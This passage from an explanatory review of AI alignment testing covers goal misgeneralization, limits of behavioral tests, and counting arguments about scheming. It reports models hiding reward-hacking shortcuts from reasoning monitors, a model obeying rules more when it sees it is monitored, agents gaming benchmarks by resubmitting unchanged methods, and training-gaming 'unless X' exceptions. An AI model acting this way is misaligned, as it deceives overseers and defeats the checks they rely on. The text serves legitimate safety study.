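Dubiński and colleagues suggest using SURF to find conditional misalignment. If the developer set it to search for hostile or harmful advice, it might find the sea theme, because sea-themed prompts that produced such advice would score higher. But SURF samples only one response per prompt, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o misbehaved in fewer than one in ten responses even with the right theme. Sampling several responses per prompt would improve the odds of finding it. SURF can also search only for failures that someone has described. Murray and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges, so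 its value for agents that act over many steps is unknown.

### When training changes the measurement

A test can also fail because training acted on the thing it measures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report on the model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

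If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model used these words at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any released model.

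Google gives this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to any measure used in training, including a classifier's score or an estimate based on the model's activations. The developer needs at least one measure that training never uses, such as checking the solutions directly.

### Automated search for remedies

AI agents can now search for training methods far faster than people can, which makes it easier to overfit a test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could train for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible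 improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is close to zero if any one share is close to zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports the best results, ranging from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking. The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, although they could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

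Chen and colleagues tested the methods in three ways beyond the agents' benchmarks. For every failure, the top method improved on the original model in a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested their choices on models up to 4.7 times larger and with Petri, a tool in which another model invents new scenarios and talks with the tested model. The gains carried over to the larger models, and nearly all the Petri comparisons favored the trained model. Nobody had used Petri to choose these methods, so it was a cleaner test than the unseen benchmark.

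Using several benchmarks was important. When a team optimized against only one prompt injection benchmark, it achieved 70.9 percent of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but only 2.0 percent on a second and −11.9 percent on a third, where performance got worse. Optimizing against a single test of harmful requests also rewarded models for refusing too much. On one such test, methods that failed a separate check for needless refusals achieved 80.1 percent of the possible improvement, while those that passed achieved 28.6 percent.

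Higher benchmark scores did not always mean safer behavior in conversation. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the method that did best on the deception benchmark scored 5.7, while a method with a middling benchmark score got 5.4. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they cannot tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed. They also note that the winning benchmark scores are biased upward because each is the highest of roughly 150. They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, including 26 in which the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

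The capability checks were weak. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

All of these tests measured the failure the agents had been working on. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unseen benchmarks with the same underlying mechanism. For deception, they tested lying under pressure and excluded lying on instruction because they considered it a different mechanism. The results therefore show that the methods generalize to new scenarios, but not that they prevent related failures. The researchers also did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

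In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to address all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples achieved 65 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But here Sonnet 5 optimized against Petri itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

People can also misjudge what such agents have done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that researchers at Arcadia Impact often formed wrong impressions from the agents' long logs, and that the scores the agents raised often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

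One inexpensive check would be to run the winning method for each of the ten failures on the benchmarks for the other nine. A developer worried about proxy goals could go further and have one team build situations that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. The team would keep these hidden from the agents searching for a remedy and use them only once, after the agents have finished.

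## Whether a finite set of training situations can rule out proxy goals

Each distinguishing situation that a developer adds to training rules out the proxy goals that do badly in it. The argument that this can never rule out all of them is short:

1. Training covers a finite number of situations.
2. Many goals call for the same behavior as the intended goal in all of those situations.
3. Some of these goals call for different behavior elsewhere.
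4. Training rewards behavior only in the situations it covers, so these goals earn the same reward as the intended one.

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe a level completely, so there are 1,024 possible levels, and the agent goes either left or right in each. If a developer trains the agent on 1,000 of them, a rule that gives the correct direction in every training level can still give either direction in the other 24. About 17 million rules ($2^{24}$) fit the training levels, and only one of them is correct in all 1,024. Training on another level halves the number of rules that fit, but only training on every level would reduce it to one, and real environments have far too many situations for that.

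### Acting as intended unless X

There is a simple recipe for a rule that fits any finite training set and still goes wrong. Choose a condition X that never holds in training, and define

$$\pi_X(s) = \begin{cases} \pi^*(s) & \text{if X does not hold in } s \\ \pi'(s) & \text{if X holds in } s \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the intended policy and $\pi'$ is any other. An agent could get the coin unless the level contains two coins, for example, and otherwise run right. The developer can add levels with two coins, but then three coins will serve as X.

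Most of these rules matter little in practice, because nothing in training would push an agent toward an exception for three coins. An exception for the end of training is more worrying. A capable system that can recognize training and has an unintended goal may have a reason to act as intended until training is over, and that reason is much the same whatever the goal is. The developer cannot remove this exception just by adding situations, because every added situation is part of training. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues saw related behavior in Kimi K2.6, which followed company rules far more often when a file showed that the session was monitored.

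*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of the argument for tests. If two policies act alike in every interaction that a finite test can produce, no test result based on behavior can show which of them a model follows. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such policies exist. In one example, an agent has to get past lava. All 1,000 test layouts have a bridge with guardrails, but only half of the layouts in deployment do. An agent that takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce passes every test, and so does an agent that needs guardrails to find its way. The tests therefore cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill.

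Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behavior can differ between testing and deployment:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference between testing and deployment in the probability of any kind of action. $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the model's input $Z$ reveals about the regime $R$ (test or deployment). If $I$ is 0.005, then $V$ is at most 0.1. The model could guess the regime correctly at most 55 percent of the time, and could take a harmful action at most 10 percentage points more often in deployment. Once $I$ reaches 0.5, the upper limit on $V$ is 1, which rules nothing out. Making tests resemble real use helps, but 10 percentage points would still be far too many for an action such as sabotage.

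### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about goal misgeneralization and then apply it to honesty. They use these definitions:

- A training strategy is a choice of objective, data and algorithm.
- An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on every one of them.
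- Training is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde U$ if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution.
- $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$ if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$.

**Lemma.** Suppose a training strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. If training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the strategy may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

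To prove this, take an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ optimally everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for $U$ on every training distribution, so the strategy may produce it. But it performs very badly on $U$ in the distribution where the two objectives diverge.

In the original CoinRun levels, the intended goal $U$ could be getting the coin and the proxy $\tilde U$ reaching the right end. Moving the coin away from the right end in a few levels removes this ambiguity, since an optimal agent must then fetch the coin. But the agent could still have learned to get the coin unless X, where X is some condition that never occurs in training.

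The application to honesty concerns an AI that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's feedback. If the engineer is right about every training example, reporting whether the code is correct earns the same reward as predicting what the engineer would say. The two give different answers when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a strategy indifferent between capable agents may produce one that predicts the engineer. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, then under some further conditions every robustly capable agent predicts the engineer. That second case would be one of wrong feedback rather than goal misgeneralization.

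The theorem gives no probabilities. The paper defines a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Its standard is that a method must produce an honest agent with certainty, so a method that failed in one training run in a billion would not meet it. The theorem would not apply if a developer knew that the learning method reliably favored the intended goal, because the assumption of indifference would be false. The theorem also covers only feedback on behavior, and does not address what a developer could achieve by using the model's internals.

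### What a clean test establishes

Finite testing can still limit how often a system fails. If it fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

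This is the rule of three, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe as very accurate for large $n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

With no failures in 10,000 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.03 percent. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would show no failures less than 5 percent of the time. At a rate of 0.03 percent, a system that handles a million requests a day could fail 300 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

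The trials also have to be independent. If the 10,000 trials are 100 scenarios with 100 phrasings each, and the phrasing never changes the outcome, they count as only 100 trials and the limit is 3 percent.

More importantly, the limit holds only for the distribution the developer drew the trials from. Suppose a model always fails when X holds, and X never occurs in the test but holds in 1 percent of real use. The model can pass every trial and still fail in at least 1 percent of real use, which is more than 30 times the limit.

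### Learners do not pick rules at random

The 17 million rules in the earlier example matter less if a learner would never settle on most of them. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports that networks with randomly drawn parameters tend to compute simple functions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) starts from a trained network and estimates how much of the surrounding parameter space produces almost identical behavior. Networks that had overfitted their training data and generalized badly occupied smaller regions, so training may be less likely to end up in them.

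It is less clear how much of this bias comes from the training algorithm. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared ordinary training of small image classifiers on 30, 300 or 600 images with a random choice among all the parameter settings that fit those images. Ordinary training did better on new images, but its advantage generally shrank as the number of training images grew. With more data, more of the bias seems to come from the structure of the network.

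A bias toward simple rules can explain how a learner succeeds even though many bad rules fit the training data. Suppose the learner tries a million rules, chosen without looking at the data, and keeps one that gets all 2,000 examples right. The chance that any rule with an error rate above 1 percent passes this test is at most $10^6 \times 0.99^{2000}$, or about 0.002. This bound grows with the number of rules tried, and the learner needs to try only a few if it favors simple rules and a good rule is simple.

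But this calculation concerns errors on the training distribution. Always going right makes no errors in ordinary CoinRun levels, so training on more of them would not rule it out. As Pakman and colleagues point out, whether a rule generalizes well depends on both the training data and where the rule is tested.

Simplicity can even favor the proxy. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a post that summarizes a discussion at a summer school, suggests that going to the end of a CoinRun level is a simpler goal than going there and picking up a coin. It argues that in a space of three parameters, a goal that fixes one of them leaves a surface of possible networks, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, which training is less likely to hit. This is a conjecture without experiments, and one commenter thinks the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

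### The dispute over counting arguments

Researchers disagree about how reassuring inductive bias should be. Much of the debate concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument. An AI that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any goal, so there are more possible schemers and, other things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith is more convinced by a looser argument that scheming should be taken seriously because there are many ways to end up with a schemer.

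Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalize. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions fit the training data, and almost all of them are useless on other problems. Such networks still generalize to new problems.

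Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers deliberately trained classifiers to do badly on new data. These classifiers were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on the test data, where ordinary training reached 98.5 percent. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers is no evidence about what training will produce, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

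One answer is to count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Suppose a program has 20 bits. A goal that takes 12 bits to specify leaves 8 free, so 256 programs have that goal. A goal that takes 15 bits leaves 5 free, so 32 programs have it. A simpler goal therefore has more programs, which is consistent with networks generalizing well. But if the intended goal takes 12 bits and 1,000 proxy goals take 15 bits each, the proxies together have 32,000 programs, 125 times as many as the intended goal.

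Steven Byrnes gives a similar answer in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. He adds that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so training would not rule out any of these goals. Another commenter points to CoinRun, where moving the coin in about 2 percent of levels was enough to teach agents to seek it, even though a vast number of contrived rules also fit those levels. Byrnes accepts that scheming is far beyond CoinRun agents and that it takes more computation than honesty. The CoinRun result is therefore good evidence that simple agents don't learn contrived exceptions, but weak evidence about systems that can recognize when they are being trained.

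Any count also depends on how the possibilities are described. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if a point is picked along a random radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is picked at random inside the circle. In the comments, the post's author accepts counting as some evidence, but gives it less weight the less it reflects how training works. Simplicity has a similar problem. Carlsmith finds that discussions of it are often vague, and notes that Hubinger uses the term for the length of an algorithm's code, which may be a poor guide to what a network learns easily.

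Belrose and Pope make a strong case against counting functions as if all were equally likely. But good generalization does not show that a system has learned the intended goal, since CoinRun agents played new levels skillfully and still ran past the coin. These agents were not scheming, so ordinary proxy goals can arise even if scheming is very unlikely. Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal is only a way of describing behavior, but the agents still behave wrongly when the coin moves. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

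### What could replace complete coverage

A developer who cannot cover every situation needs another way to rule out the remaining goals, or to make them less harmful.

Assuming that a system's values follow a simple pattern can greatly reduce the number of situations needed. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million possible situations. But if the value a system places on a situation is a fixed starting amount plus a fixed amount for each feature present, then 21 measurements, one with no features and one with each feature alone, determine the value of every situation. The preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents came close to this pattern. However, those 21 measurements cannot confirm that the pattern holds in other situations, and an exception for an X that is missing from the list of features would break it.

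Inspecting models' internals could distinguish two models that behave the same in every test, and pseudo-inputs are one proposed way to use this evidence. Santos-Grueiro also suggests looking beyond behavior, but considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a habit limited to certain contexts.

Minimax regret training could replace complete coverage if the developer knows that the space of levels contains the situations that matter. A developer can realistically know this for a maze, but not for an assistant that works on the open internet.

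An agent that is unsure of its goal can be cautious without knowing which goal is right, by asking a person or acting safely. But an agent that has already settled on an unintended goal, and acts as intended only until training ends, has no such uncertainty to make it cautious.
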